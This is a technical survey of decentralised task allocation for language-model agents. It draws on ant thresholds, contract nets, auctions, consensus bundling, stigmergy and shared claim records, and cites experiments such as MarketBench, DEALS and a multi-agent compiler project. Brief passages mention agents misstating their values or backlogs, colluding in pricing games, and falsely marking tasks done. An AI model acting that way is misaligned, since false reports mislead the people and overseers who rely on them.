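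The field trials give good evidence that encounters matter. Fewer ants left the nest when foragers were kept out of it, although this did not reduce the colony's need for food or the supply of seeds in the desert. Experiments with artificial ants coated in the chemicals of real ones also support a direct effect of contact. According to *Interactions Increase Forager Availability and Activity in Harvester Ants*, bees and wasps seem to use encounters too, and honeybees have a "stop signal" that may counter recruitment. But none of this rules out thresholds. In the Scientific American interview *Decoding the Remarkable Algorithms of Ants*, Gordon explained that an ant goes out only when its rate of interaction is high enough, which amounts to a threshold for encounters.

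Fixed thresholds can also explain some ant behaviour. Bonabeau, Deneubourg and Theraulaz (1998) showed that they can account for experiments by the biologist E. O. Wilson, in which ants switched tasks when the mix of worker sizes in a colony changed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant*, found a division of labour even among near-identical workers and think differences in their thresholds are the likely cause.

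Ulrich and colleagues ran a more demanding test, using cameras to track 120 small colonies of clonal raider ants, whose genotype, age and size they could control. If two types of ant differ only in their thresholds, they should behave more differently when mixed than when apart, mixed colonies should divide their labour more strongly, and every colony should do the same average amount of work. Mixing larger and smaller workers did make their behaviour differ more. But mixing ages had no detectable effect on behavioural differences, and mixing genotypes made the ants behave more alike. Single-type colonies also differed in their average behaviour.

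A broader model reproduced all these patterns when it allowed workers to differ in efficiency and larvae to differ in the demand they created. In a mixed colony, the efficient ants did more work to make up for the others. Ants can become more alike by responding to a shared signal, without influencing each other directly, so convergence alone is not evidence for the encounter account. Specialisation also does not prove that workers have different thresholds. *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model* cites a study in which the location of tasks alone produced short-term specialists.

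Gordon objects to the phrase "division of labour" and prefers "task allocation". In her view, "division of labour" implies that ants have lasting specialities caused by something inside each ant, though experiments show workers changing task when conditions change. Wilson's early theory linked tasks to body size, but in about 276 of 326 ant genera the workers are all much the same size. Adam Smith argued for dividing labour because people improve with practice. The evidence that insects do the same is mixed. Experienced foragers in one honeybee colony carried larger loads, but in a study of 11 ant colonies the more specialised ants were no more efficient. Gordon argues that colonies withstand losses because their workers are interchangeable.

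This objection is strong against fixed castes but weaker against models with temporary specialities. Ulrich and colleagues use "division of labour" for any consistent difference in behaviour, whatever its cause. The warning about causes applies to software too. If ten copies of a model have the same tools and prompt, the one that has reviewed the most code may be no better at reviewing than the others and may just have started nearest to the queue.

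### Setting the signals and gains

Roboticists have used such rules for physical work. In *Division of Labour in a Group of Robots*, Labella, Dorigo and Deneubourg had robots retrieve objects, and each robot adapted its behaviour to its own experience. The group became more efficient and divided its labour, and the robots best at retrieving were more likely to become active retrievers.

For software, the designer first needs a signal that agents can read with little overhead and that rises when work is left undone. Candidates include queue length, the age of the oldest request and the number of failing tests. The designer then chooses the gains, the numbers that determine how strongly an agent responds. In a threshold rule, these are the threshold, the steepness of the curve, the chance of quitting and any rates of learning and forgetting. In an encounter rule, they are the effects of a return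 and a departure, the decay and the minimum rate.

A delay in the signal can spoil a reasonable choice of gains. Suppose twenty agents with a threshold of 10 check a queue of ten long jobs every minute, and the count falls only when an agent finishes a job. About ten agents join at the first check. The signal is still 10 at the second, so about five more join, and two or three more at the third. If the count falls as soon as an agent starts a job, the later agents stay out. The models suggest the following diagnoses for common faults:

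| What the operator sees | Likely cause | Adjustment to try |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent responds at once | Identical thresholds with a steep curve | Vary the thresholds, flatten the curve or add random delays |
| The number of workers swings between too many and too few | A late signal or an overly strong response | Count jobs when they start, and reduce the gain |
| A task remains undone while agents sit idle | A high threshold, or a signal that only successful workers produce | Lower the threshold, or make the signal grow with waiting time |
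| Agents continue a fruitless search | A high minimum rate and no time-out | Lower the minimum and add a time-out |
| Nobody takes over from a failed specialist | Thresholds that have risen too far | Cap the thresholds or slow the forgetting |

### Tests with language-model agents

Few studies have yet tested these rules with language-model agents, and most of those use the general idea but not the threshold formula. *Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in a foraging simulation, ants controlled by a language model did about as well as rule-based ones, and colonies that mixed the two often did better than either kind alone. In *LLM-Foraging* (2026), an ordinary foraging program runs each simulated robot and calls a language model only after a delivery, an empty-handed return or a long unsuccessful search.

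A shared threshold can cause the swings the theory predicts. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), agents decided whether to visit a bar that became unpleasant when more than 60% of them were there. They repeatedly entered and left, and attendance settled slightly above the threshold. The agents' wish for company also affected the result, and the experiment used only one model and a few trials.

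Zou and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison. In their language tasks, each agent held one piece of the information and could exchange messages only with its neighbours. They compared a hand-coded rule based on signals that expire with Waggle, a system that trained a model to choose its action, its message and whether to change its commitment from the same kind of local view. All agents in a group followed the same rule.

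| Number of agents | No messages | Hand-coded rule | Waggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.7% | 77.6% | 86.3% |
| 32 | 9.8% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| 64 | 11.7% | 15.0% | 58.2% |

The hand-coded rule worked well for 32 agents and was almost useless for 64, so success in a small trial is weak evidence that a rule will work in a larger group. The result doesn't refute the threshold model, because it came from a different rule. Waggle solved only 17.1% of the hardest tasks with 64 agents, and it relied on fixed software to check messages and delete old signals. When Zou and colleagues removed either the handling of conflicting evidence or the ability to reverse a commitment, the group could no longer recover from an early mistake.

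*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026) also uses expiring signals. Its agents improve a shared piece of work by responding to local measures of its quality. This method solved 86.7% of the easy problems, against 33.3% for the next-best method. The decay is meant to stop the group from settling too early on a poor solution, and tests without it suggested that it helps.

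An agent must also judge when to leave a task alone. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), agents could abstain from tasks, and Claude did so 8.6% of the time, compared with 0.8% for GLM-5. Self-organisation helped strong models, but weak ones did better with a rigid structure. A low threshold for taking on tasks is risky for a model that rarely recognises its own limits, since it may take on work it cannot do.

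A backlog also doesn't show which agent would do the job best. *DEALS* (2026) routes questions among three agents using their backlogs and an estimate of how well each would answer. A gain, V, sets how much weight answer quality gets. At V = 0, the agents produced roughly equal numbers of final answers. At V = 80, in a group that used different models, the stronger agent received more of the work. Changing V affected accuracy less when all three agents used the same model, because their abilities were so similar.

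## Allocating tasks by bids and negotiation

Bidding lets a group consider how well each agent would do a task, which a backlog alone does not show. Each agent considers its own workload, tools and position when it bids, so nobody has to gather that information in one place. However, the agents must exchange messages for every task, and the allocation can be no better than the estimates in the bids.

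### The Contract Net

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described how a network of computers could share out work through contracts. Each contract goes through four steps:

1. Announcement. An agent with a task to give out becomes its manager. It broadcasts a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain and a deadline.
2. Bid. Agents that meet the conditions rank the task against others on offer. An idle agent then bids on the task it prefers and describes its relevant abilities.
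3. Award. The manager ranks the bids as they arrive. It can award the contract as soon as one is satisfactory, or wait for the deadline. The winner becomes the contractor and receives the data it needs.
4. Report. The contractor sends a final report, and interim ones if the manager wants them. The manager can also end the contract early, which ends any subcontracts too.

Smith tried the protocol in a simulated network that mapped vehicle traffic. Some nodes had computing power but no sensors, and others had sensors but little computing power. Managers chose sensor nodes to get a good spread of positions and sensor types, while the sensor nodes chose the nearest manager so that communication would be reliable. A bid therefore contained a node's position and a list of its sensors, with no price.

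"Manager" and "contractor" describe an agent's role in a single contract. If an agent wins the job of adding currencies to an online shop's checkout and announces the invoice templates as a separate task, it is the contractor for the checkout and the manager for the invoices. It may also be reviewing code for the agent that takes on the invoices. Each job has a chain of command, but no agent heads all of them. An overseer can use the chain to trace each result to the agent that ordered it and the agent that produced it.

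If a contractor fails, its manager can detect the failure and announce the task again. A failed manager is probably harder to replace, because its contractors have no agent to report to.

An announcement may also attract no bids. The manager can ask agents to reply immediately with their reason for not bidding. If every agent is busy, the manager can wait and try again. If none is eligible, it can loosen the eligibility conditions. If they all prefer other tasks, it can wait for those to finish or do the job itself. When the whole network is busy, Smith reverses the procedure and lets idle agents advertise themselves, so that announcements no agent can answer don't clog the network.

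Smith called some of the other choices tentative. Bids are binding, and an agent can have several outstanding, so it may win more contracts than it can start and leave some queued. Letting agents refuse awards would prevent this, but would add at least one message per contract. The protocol suits large, fairly independent tasks, because negotiating over small ones can take more effort than it saves. The designer must also decide how a manager should compare bids, and an obvious rule can give a poor result.

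### Where the highest bid goes wrong

Suppose three agents bid their true values for three tasks, and each can take only one:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Agent B | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent C | 4 | 2 | 3 |

If the highest remaining bid wins each time, A gets task 1 for 9 points. B then gets task 2 for 3 and C gets task 3 for 3, a total of 15. The best assignment gives task 2 to A, task 1 to B and task 3 to C, for a total of 8 + 8 + 3 = 19.

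The greedy rule gains one point by giving task 1 to A instead of B. But task 2 then goes to B, who values it at 3, instead of A, who values it at 8, so the net loss is four points. A's bid of 9 shows how much A values task 1, but not that A, unlike B, has an alternative almost as good.

Prices can reveal this. Each task starts at a price of zero, and the agents outbid one another in small steps. All three agents want task 1 at first. Once its price passes 1, A does better with task 2, which is still free, and C does better with task 3. B keeps task 1, and the total is 19. With three agents and whole-number values, steps smaller than one third guarantee the best total, though small steps can require many messages.

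The group could also re-auction tasks after the greedy allocation. Offering task 1 alone would not help, because B would gain only 5 by exchanging task 2 for it, while A would lose 9. But if A and B offer tasks 1 and 2 as a package, they can see that swapping would raise their total from 12 to 16, recovering all four points that the greedy allocation lost.

A different remedy is to let one agent hold a bundle of tasks. If A can do two tasks and their values add up, the greedy rule gives A tasks 1 and 2. C takes task 3, so the total is 9 + 8 + 3 = 20, but B has nothing to do.

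### Agreeing on winners without an auctioneer

Each of these auctions needs some agent to collect the bids. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, removed that role for fleets of autonomous vehicles. In their consensus-based bundle algorithm, every agent keeps its own list of the winning bids, and neighbours compare lists until they all agree. The algorithm repeats three steps:

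1. Each agent builds a bundle. It adds one task at a time, always choosing the one that adds most value to what it already holds, and only where it can beat the highest bid it knows of.
2. Each agent sends its neighbours its list of the highest bid and the winner for every task, with times that show how recent the information is.
3. Agents resolve conflicts. The higher bid wins, and when two lists disagree about a third agent, the more recent information counts. An agent that loses a task also drops every task it added afterwards, since it valued those on the assumption that it would be doing the lost one.

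Suppose A, B and C use this method with bundles of up to two tasks, and A and C can each talk only to B. A chooses tasks 1 and 2, B chooses the same two, and C chooses 1 and 3. After the first exchange, B sees that A has outbid it on both tasks and drops them. C sees B's bid of 8 for task 1 and drops that task, along with task 3, which it had added after task 1. C then bids 3 for task 3 again, and B can't beat that. In the second exchange, B passes A's bids on to C, and all the lists agree. The total is 20.

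The algorithm reaches the same result as a central greedy procedure would with the same bids, so it has the same weakness. If each agent could hold only one task, the agents would agree on the assignment worth 15. They would also agree on it if A could hold two tasks but the delay in starting task 2 cut its value to A from 8 to 2, because B would then win task 2 with a bid of 3.

In synchronised rounds on a fixed network, agreement takes at most as many rounds as the number of tasks multiplied by the number of links between the two agents furthest apart. The limit in this example is 3 × 2 = 6 rounds, and the agents needed two. The final total is at least half the best possible one if the agents have accurate information about the situation and adding a task to a bundle never makes another task more valuable.

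Software work can easily break the second condition. An agent that has read a module to fix one bug can often fix the next bug there with less effort, so the second task becomes more valuable to it once it holds the first. A designer can reduce the problem by offering closely related bugs as a single task. The guarantee also applies only to the values in the bids, not to the quality of the finished work.

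Later versions make the method easier to use when conditions change. *Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation*, by Buckman, How and Choi, describes how a team of drones can fit in new tasks by reopening only some of its existing assignments. Guillet, Grand and colleagues let agents bid on behalf of others, so the same allocation scheme can range from full decentralisation to full human control. An operator could therefore redirect a robot by entering a bid for it.

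### Late and lost messages

Old information and missing messages cause different problems. If agents have inconsistent information about the situation, Choi and colleagues' algorithm can still produce an assignment without conflicts, but it no longer guarantees at least half the optimum. For example, if B bids based on where it was a minute ago, it may win a task that C is now closer to, though the task will still be done only once.

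If messages stop getting through, two agents can do the same task. Suppose the link between B and C fails before the first exchange. C never learns of the higher bids for task 1 and starts on it, while A does the same task. The agents on each side of the break agree among themselves, so neither side can detect the duplication. The tool that carries out a hard-to-reverse action, such as a payment, should therefore reject a second attempt.

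The Contract Net can tolerate late bids, which at worst lead the manager to choose a less suitable contractor. But Smith assumed that the underlying network delivered messages reliably. If it doesn't, a lost award can leave the manager waiting for a contractor that never received it. Smith required contractors to explicitly accept or refuse contracts awarded without an auction. Requiring the same reply after an auction would let the manager detect a lost award.

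### Agents that misjudge their own ability

Even with perfect communication, a bid may be wrong because the agent doesn't know how well it will do. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, asked six language models to estimate, before starting, their chance of completing each of 93 software-repair tasks. They then calculated bids from the estimates. Each model bid separately for a contract with a random maximum price between $0 and $1 and a $2 penalty for failure. If p is the stated chance of success, the break-even bid in dollars is

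bid = (computing cost + 2 × (1 − p)) / p

Leaving out computing cost, an agent that states a 93% chance asks for $0.15. One that states 63% asks for $1.17, which is too high to win at any price in the range. Three of the models succeeded equally often but won very different numbers of contracts:

| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success rate | Contracts won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 93% | 81% | 85% |
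| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 81% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 81% | 5% |

All six models also underestimated how many tokens they would need. Gemini expected to use about 1,800 per task and used about 56,000.

In a further test, the six models competed for 50 of the tasks under a scoring rule that the operator applied, and completed 23. When a single call to GPT-5.2-pro assigned the tasks instead, the same models completed 27. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the market's lower score mainly to Gemini, whose aggressive bids took tasks from better-suited models. But an earlier run of the same market had completed 29, so the gap could be due to chance, and the test doesn't show that either method is better. The models are also about a year old, and newer ones may judge their own abilities more accurately.

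Showing each model a summary of its past results before it estimated its chances of success cut the average calibration error, the gap between stated and actual success rates, from 0.107 to 0.062. In the competitive market, a similar summary raised the number of completed tasks to 28. But average profits in the auctions with random maximum prices hardly changed. Such a summary can reduce a model's general overconfidence without helping it predict which particular tasks it will fail.

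A buyer can also avoid relying on agents' stated confidence. Fradkin and Krishnan suggest weighting each bid by the agent's track record. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), agents bid with short plans, and the system scores each plan for cost and value. The buyer can then examine a plan before work begins. Self-assessment still matters to the bidder. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2026), which simulates a labour market for language-model agents, lists it as one of the three abilities of successful agents, along with awareness of competitors and long-term planning.

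### What it costs to make honesty pay

An agent that does know its own value may gain by misstating it. In the three-agent example, the greedy rule gives C task 3, which is worth 3 to it, but C would prefer task 1, which is worth 4. If C claims that task 1 is worth 10, it wins that task, A gets task 2 and B gets task 3. C gains a point, but the total true value falls from 15 to 14.

A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction removes this temptation. The organiser chooses the assignment with the highest total reported value, then charges each agent the amount by which its presence reduces the value the others receive. If C claims 10, it wins task 1 and the others' total falls from 16 to 10, so C pays 6 for a task worth 4 to it. If C reports honestly, it gets task 3, pays nothing and keeps 3 points. B then pays 1 for task 1, the same price at which A gave up that task in the earlier auction.

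VCG payments work only if the organiser finds the best assignment for the reported values. Someone must therefore collect all the bids and solve the whole problem, which reintroduces a central component and may be impractical when tasks need teams or schedules. Adding the payments to a greedy method such as the bundle algorithm generally does not make honest bidding the best strategy. The organiser may also need to pay a subsidy, and bidders can still collude, as language models have done in some pricing games.

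The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) summarises, applies when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation. It shows that, in general, no trading rule can guarantee an efficient result, honest reports, willing participation and a balanced budget all at once. Some auctions keep honest reports and a balanced budget by giving up a trade that would have benefited both sides.

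Subsidies can become large when a job passes through several agents. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, studied markets in which an agent buys an unfinished job, works on it and auctions the result to the next agent. The agent that finishes the job earns the final reward, and the resale prices pass part of it back to the earlier ones. Gemp and colleagues compared three payment rules:

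- The buyer pays the second-highest bid and the seller receives the highest. An agent that considers only the current sale does best by bidding honestly, but the platform has to pay the difference.
- The buyer pays the second-highest bid and the seller receives the same amount. This needs no subsidy, but the seller may receive too little to cover its costs.
- The buyer pays its own bid and the seller receives it. This needs no subsidy either, but agents have to bid below their true value to make a profit.

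If every agent had an exact copy competing with it, the two highest bids would be equal and the subsidy would disappear. But the winner's profit would disappear too, so no owner would have a reason to enter the market.

In a simulated chain of translation jobs, when only one agent could take the next step, the first rule required a subsidy of up to $0.88 on a job with a final reward of $1. Under the other two rules, the only bidder paid little or nothing, so earlier agents could not cover their costs and the market collapsed. In the pay-your-own-bid auction, two of the four bidding methods worked with only two competitors for each step, and all four worked with four competitors.

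Gemp and colleagues then applied that payment rule to language model agents. In a market for researching and answering questions, agents running a small Gemini model succeeded on 73.4% of tasks at 0.10 cents each. A single agent running the same model succeeded on 48.4% at 0.03 cents each, and one running a larger model succeeded on 78.8% at 1.06 cents each. But the market's success rate fell to 40% with a different method of learning to bid, so the auction format alone doesn't explain the gain. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, the market did about as well as a single agent with the same model (85.0% against 84.8%).

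A central language model scored how relevant each agent was to the task, so these markets were only partly decentralised. Gemp and colleagues did not test them against malicious bids or collusion, so it is unclear how well they would work among agents with different owners, including in the markets some researchers propose for safety reasons.

Language models may report more honestly when the rules reward honesty. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studied rules that pair participants according to their stated preferences. Agents told the truth more often when it was their best strategy, though some models were exceptions. The study suggests publishing plain explanations of such rules, because agents may draw on them when deciding what to report. Within one company, a designer can often avoid dishonest reporting by not rewarding agents for winning tasks.

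### Systems built for language-model agents

Four recent systems replace the central assigner in different ways. In AgentNet, each agent uses its language model and a memory of earlier work to decide whether to do a task, split it or pass it on. Yang and colleagues report in *AgentNet* that this outperforms traditional centralised systems. AgentNet has no auction, and every allocation decision requires a call to a language model.

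In AgentLance, agents bid for jobs at auction, and a winner can subcontract parts of the work, much as in the Contract Net. According to Gemp and colleagues, the bidders estimate only their own costs, while a single model estimates the value of the work. The poster *Dispersed Knowledge, Decentralized Decisions*, by Haoyang Li, Songwei Li, Xiao Liu and colleagues, describes what appears to be an earlier version of AgentLance, which weighs an agent's price against its reputation and lets agents sell solutions to one another as "patents". The market completed more tasks than a central planner, but it was tested only in simulation.

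In COALESCE, an agent compares the cost of doing a subtask itself with the cost of outsourcing it, which includes the contractor's price, delay, data transfer, integration and risk. Bhatt and colleagues report an average saving of 41.8% in 239 simulations and 20.3% on 240 real tasks with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the real tasks, the agent sometimes chose at random to learn about other options. Without this exploration, the saving fell to 1.9%, so the decision rule alone saved little.

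*DEALS*, from September 2026, allocates tasks without any extra model calls. Agents don't submit bids. Each one shares its backlog and its measured success rate for each type of task with its neighbours. Agent i then scores the option of passing a task to neighbour j:

score = Bᵢ − Bⱼ + V × (qⱼ − qᵢ)

B is the backlog, including work in progress, q is the success rate, and V is again the weight on quality. The agent passes the task to the neighbour with the highest score if that score is above 1, and otherwise keeps it. Suppose agent i has 12 tasks and succeeds half the time, while its neighbour j has 15 and succeeds 70% of the time. With V = 20, the score is −3 + 4 = 1, so i keeps the task. With V = 80, the score is −3 + 16 = 13, so i passes the task to j despite j's longer queue. A task can move at most three times.

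The success rates come from a warm-up on 200 to 700 problems with known answers, so an agent's own confidence has no effect. The experiments compared DEALS with a single agent and with the multi-agent systems AgentNet, GPTSwarm and AgentPrune. GPTSwarm learns which agents should be connected and combines their answers by vote, while AgentPrune removes redundant messages. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge questions.

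| Models in the group | Single agent | AgentNet | GPTSwarm | AgentPrune | DEALS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Qwen agents | 60% | 63% | 54% | 56% | 66% |
| Three Mistral agents | 28% | 29% | 26% | 13% | 34% |
| Three Llama agents | 49% | 37% | 50% | 39% | 53% |
| One of each | – | 58% | 54% | 51% | 67% |

Each test set had only 100 to 140 questions, so the smaller leads amount to a few questions per set. The allocation rule had its clearest effect in the mixed group, whose accuracy on the mathematics questions was 44% when agents considered only backlogs and 74% with V = 80. But at V = 80 Qwen gave about 99% of the final answers, so the system had mostly learned to send mathematics to the one agent that was good at it. A single Qwen agent scored 66% on the same questions. The solved examples that DEALS agents keep and consult probably explain part of the further gain to 74%.

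DEALS completed 4.7 to 22.7 times as many tasks per minute as AgentNet. AgentNet handles one task at a time, whereas three DEALS agents can work on 27 at once, so the difference reflects parallel work more than the quality of the allocation.

The paper discusses AgentLance and COALESCE, but its experiments did not include either of them or any central router that accounts for workload, so they cannot show whether DEALS allocates tasks better than bidding or a good central controller would. The experiments used small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, groups of at most seven agents, and networks in which every agent could reach every other. The success rates stayed fixed after the warm-up, so the router would keep sending work to an agent that had begun to fail as long as that agent's queue stayed short. DEALS also relies on honest reports from neighbours. An agent with a different owner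 could exaggerate its backlog to avoid work, or its success rate to attract more.

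## Coordinating through a shared record of the work

Auctions and routing rules such as DEALS depend on what agents report about themselves. A group needs fewer of these reports if its agents decide what to do by looking at the work itself. An agent that opens a half-finished program can often see what to do next without knowing who wrote it or how busy anyone is. Biologists call this kind of coordination stigmergy.

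### Termites, wasps and the parts of stigmergy

The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term "stigmergy" in 1959 to explain how termites rebuild their nests. Theraulaz and Bonabeau's *A Brief History of Stigmergy* describes the puzzle that each insect seems to work as if it were alone, yet the colony's work looks coordinated. Termites first drop pellets of soil at random. The pellets contain pheromone, so when one deposit happens to grow large enough, its scent attracts termites to add more pellets, and a pillar rises without any termite instructing another.

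Heylighen (2016), in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I*, generalises this to any work that leaves a trace in the environment and so stimulates further work, by the same agent or by others. As Paredes García (2026), in *Ledger-State Stigmergy*, summarises it, Heylighen's theory has four parts:

| Part | In a termite nest | In a software project |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A termite | A language-model agent |
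| Medium | The nest | The code repository |
| Trace | A scented pellet | A test that fails after someone's change |
| Stimulation rule | Drop the next pellet where the scent is strong | Repair a failing test that nobody has claimed |

A response threshold can serve as the stimulation rule. Stigmergy adds an account of where the signal comes from and how long it lasts.

Even a single agent can coordinate its own actions this way. The solitary wasp *Paralastor* builds a mud funnel in five stages, and the look of each finished stage prompts the next. In a 1978 experiment, a researcher made a hole in the neck of a funnel after the third stage. The hole resembled the one from which construction normally starts, and the wasp built a second funnel on top of the first. A language-model agent that starts each session without memory can make a similar mistake, redoing completed work because of a misleading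 note.

Since the wasp doesn't distinguish its own work from another's, a second wasp could continue the same nest. The main complication of adding agents, according to *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism II* (Heylighen, 2016), is that similar agents that perceive the same stimulus tend to go to the same place and obstruct each other. Animals that move in groups avoid this by keeping their distance. Software agents can use claims for the same purpose.

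### Kinds of trace

In quantitative stigmergy, as Theraulaz and Bonabeau call it, a stronger trace makes an action more likely. A termite, for example, becomes more likely to add a pellet as the scent gets stronger. In qualitative stigmergy, different kinds of trace prompt different actions, as the stages of the mud funnel do.

The paper wasp *Polistes* also responds to the kind of trace it finds, adding cells to a comb at sites where one, two or three walls already exist. Theraulaz and Bonabeau simulated this using building probabilities measured in real colonies (0.55 at a three-wall site and 0.057 at a two-wall site), and the resulting comb was round. When the simulated wasps built at every such site they encountered, the comb grew lobes and indentations. A strong preference for nearly finished rows was enough to produce an orderly shape. A software team could try a similar rule, such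 as completing changes that lack only one review before starting new ones.

Traces also differ in whether an agent leaves them on purpose. Researchers call coordination through deliberate marks "marker-based" and coordination through the work itself "sematectonic". The two distinctions give four combinations:

| | Strength matters | Kind matters |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate mark | The number of votes for fixing a bug | A file that reserves a task |
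| The work itself | The number of failing tests | A function with a name but no code |

Heylighen treats such differences as matters of degree. A termite's pellet is both building material and a carrier of scent. The difference between a deliberate mark and the work itself still matters to an overseer, because a mark can be false. An agent can mark a task "done" when the code doesn't run. Inspecting the code gives better evidence but takes more effort.

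### How quickly a trace should fade

A common equation for the strength τ of a trace is

τ(t+1) = (1 − ρ) τ(t) + Δ

where ρ is the share that disappears in each step and Δ is the amount that agents add. The strength settles when losses equal additions, at Δ/ρ. With ρ = 0.1 and one deposit of size 1 per step, it settles at 10. If the deposits stop, the trace keeps 90% of its strength at each step and halves in about 6.6 steps.

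| ρ | Settled strength with one deposit per step | Steps to halve after deposits stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

If the evaporation rate ρ is too low, old traces keep attracting agents after the situation has changed, and if it is too high, the group loses useful information before anyone can act on it. Self-Organization Wiki's *Stigmergy* states that traces should evaporate faster when their information goes out of date sooner. A group may therefore need several rates. A warning about a corrupted file should last until someone repairs it, while a note that an agent is busy may be worthless after an hour.

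The right evaporation rate also depends on how often agents pass. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and twenty agents take turns to visit a spot, one per step, each leaving one unit. The trace settles at 10 units just after each visit and 9 just before the next. If only one agent keeps coming, once every twenty steps, it finds about 0.14 units left from its earlier visits. For the same reason, termites form pillars only above a critical density, below which the pheromone disappears between visits. Some ant colonies also choose the nearest of several food sources this way, because the trail to a distant one can evaporate between trips.

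Digital records don't fade unless somebody programs them to. Paredes García studied programs that coordinate through a blockchain, where an expired task still marked "open" can attract useless attempts indefinitely. He suggests adding a deadline or a reward that shrinks with time. In Paredes García (2026), *Axiomatic Shared-Medium Coordination for Stigmergic Systems*, a decay rule changes the medium after each action, and a permanent record is the special case in which the rule changes nothing. If agents respond differently to fresh and old traces, the record must also keep timestamps or some substitute so that they can tell the two apart.

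### When traces do better than private memory

Khushiyant (2025), in *Emergent Collective Memory in Decentralized Multi-Agent AI Systems*, tested how traces compare with each agent's own memory. In this simulation from December 2025, simple programmed agents searched a grid for food. They could remember places, leave traces for one another, do both or do neither. With seven agents on a grid of 15 × 15 cells, the average amount of food per agent was:

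| Agents had | Food per agent |
|---|---|
| Memory and traces | 110 |
| Memory only | 104 |
| Random movement | 74 |
| Neither memory nor traces | 62 |
| Traces only | 61 |

Khushiyant suggests that agents without memory did worse than agents moving at random because they followed traces to food that had run out. That can't be the whole explanation, since agents with no traces to follow also did worse than those moving at random.

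The theory behind the simulation predicts that traces become more useful than memory above a critical density of agents. This density equals the traces' decay rate divided by the product of the agents' learning rate and their average number of contacts. Khushiyant put it at 0.230 agents per cell. In the experiments, traces began to outperform memory at about 0.20, or one agent for every five cells. On a 30 × 30 grid with 180 agents, traces scored 49.8 and memory 36.6 on a measure that combined exploration, food and coordination.

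The evidence for this threshold is weaker than it looks. Agents with memory gathered more food at every density tested, including 25.5 units against 21.1 in that comparison. The combined score also can't follow the formula given for it, which multiplies food by 15, because food alone would then have contributed about 382 points. No test on the large grids covered densities between about 0.02 and 0.20 agents per cell, so the crossover there could be much lower. In at least some of the comparisons, the "memory" agents also used traces. The simulation supports the general idea that traces need frequent visitors, but it doesn't justify using 0.20 as a design figure.

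### From blackboards to claims

Computer scientists developed shared records separately. In a blackboard system, specialised programs read a common statement of a problem and add partial solutions to it. Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system described in 1980, is a well-known example. In Linda, a coordination system from 1985, programs can also remove records from their common store, called a "tuple space". A program can claim a task by removing its record, because no other program can then take it.

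Language-model agents can use less rigid records, such as notes in ordinary prose, but they still need to avoid taking the same task. Paredes García describes a simple task board on which each task goes from open to claimed, then to done or expired. Claiming is the difficult step, because if agents A and B both read "open" before either writes its name, both may start the task. The check and the write must therefore be atomic, meaning they happen as one step that no other agent can interrupt.

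### Lock files in the compiler project

The text-file claims in Carlini's compiler project, reported in February 2026, got this property from Git, the version-control software. Each file's name identified the task, such as "parse_if_statement.txt". When an agent finished a task, it merged in the others' changes, uploaded its own and deleted the text file. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

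The group wrote a 100,000-line compiler over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. It can build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, for three processor families. Dividing the work was easy while many separate tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different one. When agents got stuck, they often left a running list of failed approaches, so a later session didn't have to repeat them.

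The method stopped working when the agents began to compile the kernel. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents made no more progress than one would have. The lock files probably couldn't help because the record showed a single large task, with no separate parts to claim.

Carlini solved this by changing the test to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the files the agents' compiler had compiled. Different selections exposed different bugs, so the agents could work in parallel again. Some bugs appeared only when the agents' compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, and finding those pairs required another technique.

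Claims also did not prevent overlap between tasks. Agents often rewrote functions that already existed elsewhere in the code, and Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. Near the end, new features frequently broke old ones, so he added automatic tests that rejected such changes.

### Merging simultaneous edits

Sixteen agents with separate copies see each other's work only when they exchange changes. Pugachev (2025), in *CodeCRDT*, let agents edit one live document instead. The system uses conflict-free replicated data types, or CRDTs, which are data structures whose copies always merge into the same state, whatever order the edits arrive in. One agent writes an outline of the program with gaps marked "TODO". Up to five others fill the gaps in four steps:

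1. The agent looks for an unclaimed gap.
2. It writes its name beside the gap.
3. It waits 50 milliseconds and reads the name again.
4. If its own name is still there, it starts. Otherwise it looks for another gap.

When two agents write their names against the same gap at once, a fixed rule picks the same winner in every copy. Pugachev's proof that at most one agent can succeed assumes that all copies agree by the end of the wait. However, half of all updates take more than 50 milliseconds to arrive, and one in twenty takes more than 200. An agent can therefore see its own name in its copy and start work before it receives the update that gave the gap to another agent.

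The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to build six small web applications, with 50 runs of each in sequence and 50 in parallel.

| Application | Time in sequence | Time in parallel | Change in time | Change in code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 45 s | 36 s | −21% | −11% |
| Registration form | 56 s | 52 s | −7% | +10% |
| Text editor | 69 s | 64 s | −7% | −12% |
| Work timer | 56 s | 76 s | +36% | +82% |
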